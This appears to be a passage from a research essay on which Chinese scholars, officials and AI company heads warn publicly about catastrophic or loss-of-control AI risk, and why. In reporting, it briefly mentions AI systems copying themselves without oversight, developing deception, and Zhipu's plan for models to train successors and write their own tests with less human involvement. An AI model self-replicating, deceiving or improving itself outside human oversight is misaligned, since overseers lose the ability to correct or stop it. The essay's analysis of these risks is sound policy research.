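Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, said the government had supported the association's founding. Nobody has said publicly which ministry gave the support. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the scholars were genuinely worried about catastrophe. If they are right, officials could join those discussions and scholars could gain a respectable platform without the two sides agreeing about the danger.

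On that platform the founders could use strong language. In the launch document, they called for agreed thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to people. In the Chinese version, they kept the existential risk but softened the remedy, calling only for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds.

Fu ended her article about the launch by defending openly released models, disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS. Chinese companies are leading producers of such models. She may well believe the argument, but her article also shows how easily a well-connected speaker can combine a warning about AI with support for Chinese industry.

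### A safe topic, not a safe profession

Professors in China are not free to say whatever they think. Tsinghua suspended the law professor Xu Zhangrun in 2019 after he published essays attacking Xi's rule. Police detained him for several days in July 2020, and the university dismissed him. A post at a state research institution doesn't guarantee protection either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in 2024 the authorities detained Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he criticised economic policy in a private chat group.

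Xu worked at the same university as Yao and Xue, but they spoke about different subjects. Someone who warns that machines may escape control isn't blaming the Party for anything. The warning also implies that a strong state should supervise companies more closely, which Party officials have no reason to resent.

Chinese media make the same distinction. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Most of the Chinese writers treated the warnings seriously, and 85 percent of the pieces took no side. But only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Among pieces about the essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, only 18 percent mentioned it. One financial news service translated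 nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed the Party to "large state entities". The study attributes these cuts mostly to cautious individual editors, since the originals are freely available in China.

These findings also raise a problem for the institutional cover explanation. The writers included bloggers and technology journalists with no university behind them, and the coverage of Amodei's essay probably had over a million readers. If a blogger can tell his WeChat followers that superintelligence may end in disaster, it isn't obvious why a scholar needs Tsinghua's protection to do so. Perhaps institutional backing matters more for giving a warning in one's own name than for repeating a foreigner's, since a blogger can always say he was only summarising. It may also matter more for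 people whose words officials will notice.

### September 2026 and the limits of cover

The Chinese press relayed warnings of extinction without hostility in early September 2026. On the 10th, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist had admitted no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI. The same day, the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the Party's main newspaper, carried a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening of the *Global Times* article, which summarises the warning without rebutting it.

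Four days later the *Global Times* attacked Amodei, who had published an essay on 12 September asking leading laboratories to slow down and had also called for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Its editors called this a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). They did not dismiss the danger, but argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

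The paper returned to the subject on 18 September in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), where its reporters accused American executives of using safety to protect their lead. Analysts they quoted said costly tests and audits would hurt smaller rivals more than the leaders. The reporters accepted that there were "legitimate safety concerns" that needed global discussion. They also quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman who condemned "fear-mongering", but he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States, not one about extinction.

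None of this was aimed at Chinese professors, but Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun had signed a call for a pause in 2023, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. After September 2026, a Chinese scholar asking for a slowdown risked sounding like an American chief executive who wanted to hold China back. Institutional cover is therefore probably weakest at level 4, where scholars go from warning about AI to demanding limits on it.

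Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads, joined the criticism, telling the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect his own company's advantage. This didn't contradict Xue, since a person can object to chip controls and still fear loss of control. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carries Xiao's remark and also quotes Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu said that companies have strong incentives to make AI sound dangerous, but that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

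A year earlier Dong, another Tsinghua scholar, had given a more general reason for suspicion, arguing that defining the risks of AI has become a form of international competition. In Dong's view, Americans who emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models present Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. China prefers to call AI safety a "global public good", which implies that no small group of countries should manage it alone. Dong didn't deny that the risks are real, and called for technical research and safeguards however people define those risks.

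If Chinese officials came to share this view, talk of extinction could start to look like a foreign agenda. The outspoken scholars have some protection because they already use the Chinese phrase "global public good," which makes their warnings sound like support for China's position in international talks. Xue was the lead drafter of a 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good, and the IDAIS participants in Venice used the same words in the title of their statement two months later.

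So far, institutional cover still seems to protect people who warn about human survival. In November 2026, more than two months after the editorial, Zhang Ya-Qin told the *China Economic Times* that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the same interview he explained why he had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter. He may have brought this up because it suited the new mood, but he had refused long before the *Global Times* attack.

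### What officials had already said

Official documents show roughly when a statement about AI became safe for anyone to repeat. The table rates some of them on the same directness scale used for the speakers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes most of the entries from 2024 to July 2026.

| Date | Source | What it put on record | Level |
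|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | AI must always be under human control | 2 |
| September 2024 | AI safety framework, first version | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control | 2 |
| September 2025 | AI safety framework, second version | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first, and preventing loss of control is a principle | 2 |
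| After September 2025 | Expert commentary on the internet regulator's website | Loss of control could threaten human survival | 3 |
| May 2026 | Guidelines for AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | 2 |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" | 2 |
| November 2026 | Article in the Party journal *Qiushi* | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival | 3 |

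The levels make some of these texts seem stronger than they are. "Operational loss of control" probably means an agent that misbehaves in use, which is a smaller problem than a machine nobody can switch off. Xi's sentence states a goal and doesn't describe how control might fail. The 2024 framework is much more explicit and says that the possibility of AI developing self-awareness and seeking power can't be ruled out.

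Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed the CAIS statement in May 2023, and Zeng warned the UN Security Council about extinction that July, more than a year before the first framework appeared, so official language can't have been what first made it safe for them to speak. Singer and colleagues think the influence ran partly the other way, with prominent Chinese scientists helping to make AI safety a respectable policy subject at home by taking part in foreign statements and summits. In the meantime, the scholars had to rely on their positions and the absence of a settled policy for protection.

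For company heads the documents matter more, because they mark the date after which fear of contradicting the government was a poor excuse for silence. That date is September 2024 at the latest for level 2, and more recent for level 3. A chief executive might easily have missed an expert commentary on a regulator's website, but not an article in *Qiushi*. That article was only a few weeks old in early December 2026.

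### The instruction to DeepSeek and the travel limits

Some company heads may need permission to speak publicly about anything. The authorities told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval and asked its head, Liang Wenfeng, to keep a low profile, according to a February 2025 Reuters report published by The Sun Malaysia as *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in*. Reuters attributed both claims to one unnamed person familiar with official thinking. Dawn and other newspapers carried the same report without a second source. China's cabinet and commerce ministry didn't respond to Reuters.

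The officials' stated reason was that too much publicity would attract unnecessary attention, which had nothing to do with AI risk. An order to stay quiet would have changed little about Liang's behaviour. He had given no interviews since July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, and a former employer called him "low-key and introverted". The DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli still spoke publicly, telling a state-backed conference in November 2025 that AI would shake society. He may have had approval, or the instruction may have covered only the press.

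There are more reports of travel limits. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were advising AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, there was no formal ban, but officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province issued warnings. Officials feared that travellers would reveal technical secrets, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The Korea Times (2025) noted the parallel with Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request. According to NDTV, *The Information* reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of important research staff.

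The limits tightened in 2026. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans for people whom officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the restrictions also affected well-known start-up founders and heads of strategically important companies, and that some of their spouses and children now needed permission even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the Bloomberg report, stresses that the restrictions were not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families they covered.

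These rules are meant to keep technology and talent in China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which also drew on Bloomberg, reports that officials had grown more anxious after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo. Nothing in the reports suggests that officials wanted to stop executives from talking about extinction.

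Professors face such rules too. Newtalk noted in a later article that China had already restricted travel by important university researchers and nuclear scientists before it turned to private companies. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin still attended the London meeting in April 2026. It is unknown whether they needed permission, but if they did, they received it. Attending a foreign meeting on AI safety is a recognised part of their work, whereas officials may see a chief executive's trip mainly as a chance for secrets to leak.

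The reported travel warnings probably have a modest effect on what executives say publicly about AI risk. An executive who can't fly to London can still sign a statement online or give an interview in Beijing. But he loses the chance to spend several days with foreign scientists who take extinction seriously and to sign a text with them at the end. That could keep some company heads from signing future IDAIS statements. It can't explain who signed at the first three meetings, which took place in 2023 and 2024, before the warnings began, and one of which was in Beijing.

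### Why company heads still held back

By July 2026, a company head could have warned about loss of control by agreeing with Xi. Regulators had also used the phrase "loss of control" in guidelines for the agents that Chinese companies sell. But of the company heads examined here, only Zhipu's gave such a warning in his own words.

Institutional cover can explain this if we distinguish being allowed to discuss a topic from holding a post in which discussing it is useful. The state values company heads for other services. Liang represented the AI industry at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and met Xi soon afterwards. At the time, Chinese leaders were pushing for AI to spread quickly through the economy and for China to depend less on foreign technology. A warning from Xue helps China look responsible abroad, but one from Liang would raise doubts about a company that the government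 was presenting as a success.

Companies also have some official cover. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works under the guidance of the industry ministry. At the Paris summit, MiniMax and Lee Kai-Fu's 01.AI also joined a set of international commitments that Zhipu had signed the year before. Government backing and the protection of acting as a group were enough to get these companies to make promises, but not to get their leaders to say publicly that AI might escape control. This suggests that a lack of permission isn't the only reason company heads stay quiet.

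Chinese officials also tend to warn about other people's models. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese executive could safely repeat that. But even with the Party's full permission to discuss loss of control, he might dread saying that his own next model could resist human control, because a regulator could reasonably ask why he was planning to release it. Digitimes reported in September 2025 that Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because risky models have trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors.

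### Heads of state-backed laboratories

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI face many of the same demands as company heads, but they have state backing. Their organisations build models, so both men manage researchers and have projects to protect. Both organisations also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association.

Huang signed the 2023 pause letter while running such a laboratory, before any official framework had described AI escaping control. Zhou speaks more mildly, but his laboratory has published findings that few companies would volunteer. According to Digitimes, its researchers warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight, and singled out two DeepSeek models. A state-backed laboratory can evidently publicise a danger in a celebrated Chinese company's product.

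Cover explains this better than simply running a laboratory does, but that doesn't show that cover makes people speak. Zhou and Huang have similar backing and differ by as much as three levels, so temperament or conviction must explain some of the difference. The state may also have chosen such men partly because it trusted them to know where the limits were. In that case, the post reflects existing trust more than it provides protection.

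Zhang Hongjiang, the Beijing academy's founding chairman, fits the cover explanation less well. He was working as an investor when he said in September 2026 that national interests must yield to humanity's survival. Under a strict version of the explanation, a former executive without a public post should have stayed quiet. His years at the academy may still protect him, and speaking to a business outlet in Singapore may have protected him too. But if past connections count as cover, almost every prominent Chinese technologist has some, and the explanation is much less useful for predicting who will speak.

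Zhou and Huang also have very little to sell. They may be able to speak because the state backs them or because a warning wouldn't lose them sales, and their cases don't show which. Separating the two explanations would require the case of someone with both a public institution behind him and a product on the market.

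## Commercial exposure: what a company head stands to lose or gain by warning

Robin Li could lose many more customers by talking about danger than Zhou Bowen or Huang Tiejun, who run laboratories with little to sell. According to the commercial explanation, a warning about catastrophe may frighten customers, investors or regulators. When they react, the head of a company loses revenue for the company and often money on his own shares, while a professor loses little or nothing. On this account, a company head keeps quiet even when he is as worried as a professor who speaks out.

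The argument that commercial risk keeps company heads quiet could be wrong for several reasons. Warnings might not frighten anyone whose reaction affects the company, or professors might have money at stake too. A warning might even bring in business, which would give company heads a commercial reason to speak more.

### Where a warning could cost money

A careless remark would probably do the most harm to fundraising, because China's independent AI companies spend far more than they earn. Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent more than three times its revenue in the first nine months. Both went public in Hong Kong unusually early, which a Stockopedia columnist attributed to research costs, price wars and a shortage of venture capital caused by US-China tension.

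Zhipu listed in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and raised $552 million. In June it proposed to issue shares in mainland China as well. In July it set out to raise about $4 billion more in Hong Kong at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share, according to The Standard's *China’s Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). If a remark had taken 1 percent off the price that week, Zhipu would have raised about $40 million less, which is more than its revenue for the first half of 2025. Even the prospect of a small drop could therefore lead a chief executive to put off a warning until after the sale. These figures are not evidence that a warning would lower the price, however.

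Li, at least, doesn't avoid every subject that might unsettle shareholders. His warning about an AI bubble seems at least as likely to worry Baidu's investors as a remark about superintelligence. But he was also arguing that AI must earn money for the businesses that use it, and Baidu sells AI to such businesses.

A company head who warns about AI catastrophe could also lose customers in China. By mid-2025 Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers, including private companies and public bodies, and one of its products helps cities monitor bus traffic. A city official would find it awkward to choose a supplier whose chief executive had just said that future models might resist human control.

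Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, so their growth increasingly comes from abroad, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Foreign buyers may already have doubts about Chinese models, and a founder's warning could add to them. App stores can also cut off sales abruptly. In December 2024, Apple removed MiniMax's chatbot app Talkie from its store in some countries for about two months, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. Apple gave no reason, but MiniMax changed the app during that time to improve its risk management.

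A warning could also invite rules on the speaker's own product. Developers find the existing rules burdensome, according to Graylin and colleagues, who also noted press reports in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. A founder who called his best model dangerous would give officials a reason to keep it in China, and could lose foreign revenue. However, the laboratory heads at the conference said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly, so they may not have had this risk in mind.

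Digitimes reports that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because it is hard to win over regulators and investors with risky models. This is the most direct support for the argument, but it describes companies in general, and no chief executive has said that this is why he keeps quiet.

### What companies tell investors

Documents for investors offer a better test than speeches, because a company that sells shares has to describe what could hurt the people who buy them. If it hides a serious danger, investors who lose money may sue. Lawyers therefore list almost every risk they can think of, and both Zhipu and MiniMax included Ebola in their warnings to investors.

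If company heads privately expect a catastrophe and stay quiet only to avoid alarming customers, some of their worry might show in these documents, which few customers read. The table compares the passages on AI risk in the two Hong Kong prospectuses, Baidu's 2025 annual report and Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale. The MiniMax text is from the draft the company published before listing.

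| Company | Closest the passages come to catastrophe | Loss of control or mass harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | "inappropriate, abusive or premature usage of AI technologies" | Neither |
| MiniMax | AI may "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests" | Comes close to loss of control |
| Baidu | "some AI scenarios present ethical issues" | Neither |
| Anthropic | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Mass harm, including extinction |

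Of the three Chinese companies, MiniMax gave the most direct warning. It wrote that advanced systems could develop unanticipated abilities, "such as strategic planning or deception", and that competitive pressure could make the dangers worse. Professors at the IDAIS meetings have raised the same concerns. But MiniMax didn't reach level 2 on the scale of directness, because it didn't say that people might be unable to correct or stop such a system. The harms it listed were damage to its reputation, attention from regulators and a loss of users' trust. It was much more precise about copyright, estimating that a lawsuit by American film studios could cost it $75 million at worst.

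Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, has no known public position on AI catastrophe. MiniMax's prospectus shows that people at the company had thought about deceptive AI and were willing to tell investors about it, but lawyers write much of such a document, so it doesn't show what Yan believes.

The main risk Zhipu described to investors about AGI was that it might be technically impossible, in which case the company's spending might not pay off. Zhipu also divided the development of large models into five stages and listed the possibility of not reaching the last two, "self-perception" and "consciousness", as a risk to shareholders. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, by contrast, has warned that an AI with a consciousness of its own could have catastrophic consequences.

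Baidu (2026) filed its annual report with the American securities regulator on 17 March. The risk factor on AI mentions flawed algorithms, biased data, copyright disputes, and products that become controversial because of their effect on human rights, privacy or jobs. American companies have used nearly the same sentence about controversial products in their filings, so Baidu's lawyers may simply have followed common wording.

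The line from Anthropic comes from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. The country where a company lists can't fully explain the contrast with Baidu, because Baidu's shares also trade in New York and it reports to the same regulator.

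Chinese managers may see danger even if their companies' risk factors don't mention extinction. Risk factors describe harm to investors, and extinction is the one risk a company can safely omit, because no shareholders would be left to sue. Omitting a loss of control that falls short of extinction is less safe, because an AI system that escaped and damaged other companies' computers could ruin its developer.

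Anthropic also had less choice about what to include in its filing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly warned about catastrophe for years, and investors would have noticed if the filing had left the subject out. Companies whose leaders have said nothing don't face that comparison. So the filings partly reflect what leaders had already said and aren't independent evidence of what they think. This explanation doesn't fit Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence about ten weeks before the prospectus appeared.

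The filings support the first step of the commercial argument, that alarming talk can hurt a company. MiniMax warned that "miscommunication by company representatives" could spread quickly online and undo years of work on its brand. Zhipu said the reputation of its senior managers and scientists could affect its business, and that even a perceived misuse of AI might deter customers. Baidu warned that customers might adopt AI more slowly than expected because of worries about reliability, data security and ethics. Companies list unlikely dangers as well as likely ones, so none of this shows how large the effect would be. Anthropic also listed Amodei's reputation among its risks, and he kept giving warnings.

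### What professors and former executives have at stake

The second step of the argument, that professors have little to lose, is only partly true of those who speak most. Zhang Ya-Qin chairs the industry alliance around Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. His profile on the World Economic Forum website lists his academic posts and his past jobs at Baidu and Microsoft, but not this role. Biographies of academics rarely mention shares or advisory work, so outsiders usually can't tell how much a professor could lose.

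Still, Zhang's warnings don't threaten this interest much. He warns about future systems that outgrow human control, while the companies in the alliance want to put driverless cars on the road. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect most of their business. If he publicly called today's driving software unsafe, he would be speaking against the alliance's interests, and that would be stronger evidence that money doesn't influence him.

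Zhang Hongjiang has more at stake. His venture capital firm has invested in ByteDance, which builds some of China's most widely used models. If ByteDance followed his advice to put less effort into making models more capable, it might grow more slowly and his firm might earn less.

But Zhang, despite his financial interest in AI, may have less to lose from a single remark than a chief executive would. He told Yicai Global that nobody could rely on individual countries or institutions to "self-restrain", and he wanted supervision across borders. Rules that bound every company would slow ByteDance without letting its rivals overtake it. An investor also spreads his money over many companies, and no customer will cancel a contract with ByteDance over Zhang's remarks in Singapore.

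Zeng Yi and Xue Lan fit the argument better, since the posts they list are at universities and public institutes. Their work may even give them a reason to warn about AI. Zeng leads an institute for AI safety and governance, and such institutes find money and staff more easily if officials think AI is dangerous. That doesn't make his warnings insincere, and he was worried about AI long before the institute existed. But it would be unfair to question the motives of company heads who play down the danger and not those of researchers who study it.

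Among the academics and former executives, people with more money at stake don't speak more carefully than the others, which suggests that money isn't the main influence. Zhou Bowen has almost nothing to sell and mostly stays at level 1, whereas Zhang Hongjiang reached level 3 while working as an investor. These are only two people, and Zhou may be less worried. The pattern fits a narrower version of the argument, in which people speak carefully because they are responsible for a particular company's sales, rather than because they have a general financial interest in AI. But this version is hard to distinguish from the role explanation, because the person responsible for a company's sales usually runs it.

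### When a warning is good for business

Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for protecting AI systems, and Logogram pointed out that this gives him some incentive to stress safety. He was already calling safety an immediate worry before ChatGPT appeared, and he recommended rigorous evaluations and "full-process supervision" of how people research, develop and use AI. Officials who followed that advice would create demand for services like RealAI's. The company's chief executive, Tian Tian, has also signed an IDAIS statement.

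Some of Zhang's other views would make poor advertising for a company selling protection. He has said that people can't make machines more intelligent and also have them obey completely, because intelligent machines need some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he also dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, though stressing that risk could have helped RealAI's sales. He probably believes what he says, and his job at RealAI makes it easier for him to say it.

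Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, has the same incentive. A security firm can use warnings about AI escaping control to sell protection, while a model developer who gives the same warning is describing a fault in his own product. If commercial exposure explains who speaks out, the heads of security firms should warn more than the heads of Baidu or Moonshot. RealAI fits this prediction, but one small company is weak evidence.

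Model developers may sometimes gain from warnings too. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making a product sound impressive by calling it dangerous. In June 2026, days after it filed confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slowing AI development. Investors then valued it at $965 billion. In October, as Ortutay noted, it presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers. Anthropic's success shows that a developer can talk about extinction and still attract an enormous amount of money, but not that the warnings made it more valuable, because it also had popular products.

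Chinese founders may not have tried the same approach because they sell a different idea. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories mostly understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A warning that AI might take over the world won't appeal to customers who want a cheap and reliable digital worker. Price wars also make it harder for a company to charge extra for being careful. This is a guess about how customers think, and foreign customers might react differently. A Chinese company that spoke openly about danger could perhaps win the trust of European buyers who now avoid Chinese models.

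Chinese developers do talk about safety when it helps them get something they want. Several people at the Shanghai conference argued that American limits on chip sales make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. They may be right, but they were also asking for more chips. Their willingness to admit to foreigners that Chinese laboratories might cut corners suggests that fear of looking unsafe doesn't always keep people in the industry quiet.

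Graylin and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the silence. They found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following the rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. If so, many company heads are silent because they have no warning to give, not for commercial reasons. Commercial pressure may still help explain why their laboratories pay so little attention to loss of control. The finding comes from conversations at one trade fair and doesn't identify the laboratories.

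### DeepSeek: few sales to protect

The case of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggests that fear of losing sales does not explain why company heads stay silent about extreme risk. Liang does not discuss it in public, even though DeepSeek, according to Graylin and colleagues, has no conventional business model. They say that the company is now partly state-owned and that its valuation rests on its fame as a national champion and on expected long-term state support. For most of its history, it also had almost no outside investors to please.

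The commercial explanation could still fit Liang if DeepSeek's value depends on the state's goodwill. The government would then be the audience he most needs to avoid alarming, and it might stop seeing DeepSeek as a national champion if its founder called its work dangerous. This is plausible, but if commercial exposure includes this kind of dependence, it could explain anyone's silence, since everyone depends on someone. It would also be hard to distinguish from institutional cover, because in both cases the speaker would be worrying about what officials think.

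State ownership also creates a problem for the cover explanation, because a founder with the state as a shareholder might seem to have the same official backing that lets professors speak. The state presumably invested in DeepSeek to get good models built, and its investment doesn't give the founder permission to warn the public. Graylin and colleagues don't say which public body owns a stake or how large it is, so it's unclear how much influence officials gained.

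After Liang's private remarks to investors leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek paused its fundraising, which showed that his words can have financial consequences. The lines that spread online had nothing to do with catastrophe, but a founder who had just seen this happen would have good reason to say less about everything. We can also learn little from the leak about what he believes, because he was talking to investors. If he did fear extinction, the commercial explanation implies that he would be least likely to admit it to them.

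Liang was silent about catastrophe even when his company had few customers and almost no outside investors, so commercial risk can't explain every founder's silence. It may still influence Li and Yan, who have far more sales to protect.

His silence also cannot show how a founder behaves without commercial pressure, because he had other reasons to keep quiet. Officials reportedly told him to keep a low profile in early 2025, and a former employer described him as introverted. An introverted founder might avoid public warnings even if his company had no investors. A better test would be a talkative founder who was under no official instruction and whose company had nothing to sell, but no sitting company head in China clearly meets that description.

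DeepSeek's employees are a partial substitute, since they work under the same owners. The company's finances didn't stop Chen Deli or the developer who posted on WeChat from speaking out, though an employee's opinion is less likely than Liang's to worry a shareholder.

The company has also shown that it will accept some commercial risk for safety. Releasing models for anyone to download helped make it famous, and in July 2026 it still intended to continue. But the risk policy it published in December lets it hold back the most capable ones. A company that depended on selling those models might have found it harder to adopt such a policy.

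## The chief executive who signed: Zhang Peng of Zhipu

Zhang Peng has twice signed demands for limits on AI, although he runs a company with products to sell and investors to satisfy. But those demands go much further than his own remarks, and they don't match Zhipu's conduct well.

### From a Tsinghua laboratory to the red lines

Zhipu grew out of research by the Knowledge Engineering Group, a team in Tsinghua's computer science department, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is founder and chief scientist; Liu Debing is chairman; and Zhang is chief executive. In an interview with the investor platform Xueqiu, translated in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang said the company had aimed at AGI from the day it opened in 2019.

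In March 2024 Zhang signed the red lines that IDAIS participants drew up in Beijing, which put him at level 4 on the scale of directness. Li Hang of ByteDance signed at the same meeting, but Zhang was the only signatory from Chinese industry who ran a company that builds large models.

Two months later, at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a company, alongside other developers. The signatories voluntarily pledged to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and publish a safety framework explaining how they would assess and manage severe risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September, Tang signed the IDAIS statement in Venice.

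### Too vague to date

When Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model on 30 September 2025, Zhang said the idea of superintelligence was too vague to tie to a date, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). He thought that if AI reached or exceeded human intelligence by 2030, it might surpass people in one or a few respects and still fall far short in many others.

About three weeks later he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed.

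The remark is hard to reconcile with the signature. A government can't easily ban something too vague to define, because it would have to decide which models count. Still, a person can be unsure when a danger will arrive and want a rule in place beforehand. A less flattering interpretation is that Zhang gave up very little by endorsing a ban on something he didn't expect anyone to build soon.

He may also have signed because someone asked him. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the statement, already had a contact at Zhipu. Of the seven companies in its July 2025 index, only Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI had answered its questionnaire, according to its *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). DeepSeek hadn't answered, and the index didn't yet cover Alibaba. An invitation could therefore have reached Zhang more easily than Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu.

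### What Zhipu has done about safety

By June 2026, Zhipu still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul two years earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral hadn't either. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu Fs for risk assessment, governance and existential safety, which covers how a company plans to keep control of very advanced AI. They wrote that relying entirely on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". But they also found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products.

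Zhipu scored 0.88 overall on a scale that runs to 4.3, even with its chief executive's signature counted in its favour. Alibaba, whose leaders say almost nothing about extreme risk, scored 0.87.

In September 2026, a blogger found that Zhipu's programming tool, ZCode, which had more than two million users, was secretly encrypting users' entire project folders and uploading them to a server whenever they were logged in. Only the company could decrypt the files. Zhipu apologised twice and brought in two outside organisations to witness the repairs (元变量, 2026, *智谱唐杰，为什么急了？*). This was a breach of privacy and had nothing to do with catastrophe, but a company that misses a fault like this in its own software may miss subtler ones in its models.

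Zhipu's models are now good enough at finding security flaws for such questions to matter. Tang told investors on 31 August 2026 that the company, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in real software since GLM-5.2, according to 每经网's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity. This skill helps the people who fix flaws, but attackers could use it too.

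### A model that trains its successor

The plan that fits worst with Zhang's signatures is "fully self-training". Tang made it one of four technical priorities in a letter to staff in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company told investors what it meant. Each new model will train in an environment that the previous one built, which Zhipu itself described as a loop of recursive self-improvement. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* explains the three parts:

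1. Models generate and filter their own training data, by playing against each other and checking the results.
2. AI agents turn real tasks into exercises, try them out and write the tests that decide whether an answer is right.
3. Models help write and speed up the software on which Zhipu trains and runs them.

The first part includes spot checks by people, so the plan doesn't strictly cross the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human involvement. But the company is trying to reduce that involvement, and neither the plan nor the red line specifies how much is enough. A person who looks at one training example in a million is barely involved.

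Part of the self-improvement loop is already running. On 17 September Tang wrote that an agent powered by GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of getting a smaller model to run on Chinese chips. The job took two weeks and made the model 3.2 times faster at handling requests. He added that each task an agent finishes can become training material for its successor, but that full self-improvement was still a long way off (Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026)).

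Zhang described the same four priorities at the forum in Changsha on 9 November. According to 王 and colleagues, he said under safety that Zhipu should advance superintelligence and "superalignment" together and build ethics and the law into its models' values. Superalignment means keeping an AI that is more capable than people in line with human aims. Advancing the two together conflicts with the statement he had signed thirteen months earlier, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The positions are compatible if he meant only research into superintelligence, or if he wants a ban that binds everyone but won't hold back alone without one. American laboratory heads make the second argument when they say they would pause if their rivals did.

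### Before and after the listing

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and its market value passed HK$52.8 billion that day, according to 數碼港 (2026), the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has an office. If shareholders make chief executives cautious, Zhang should have spoken less freely after the listing. The table gives ratings for what he and Tang said or signed before and after it.

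| Date | Who | What he said or signed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zhang | Signed the Beijing red lines | 4 |
| September 2024 | Tang | Signed the Venice statement | 4 |
| September 2025 | Zhang | Called superintelligence too vague to date | None |
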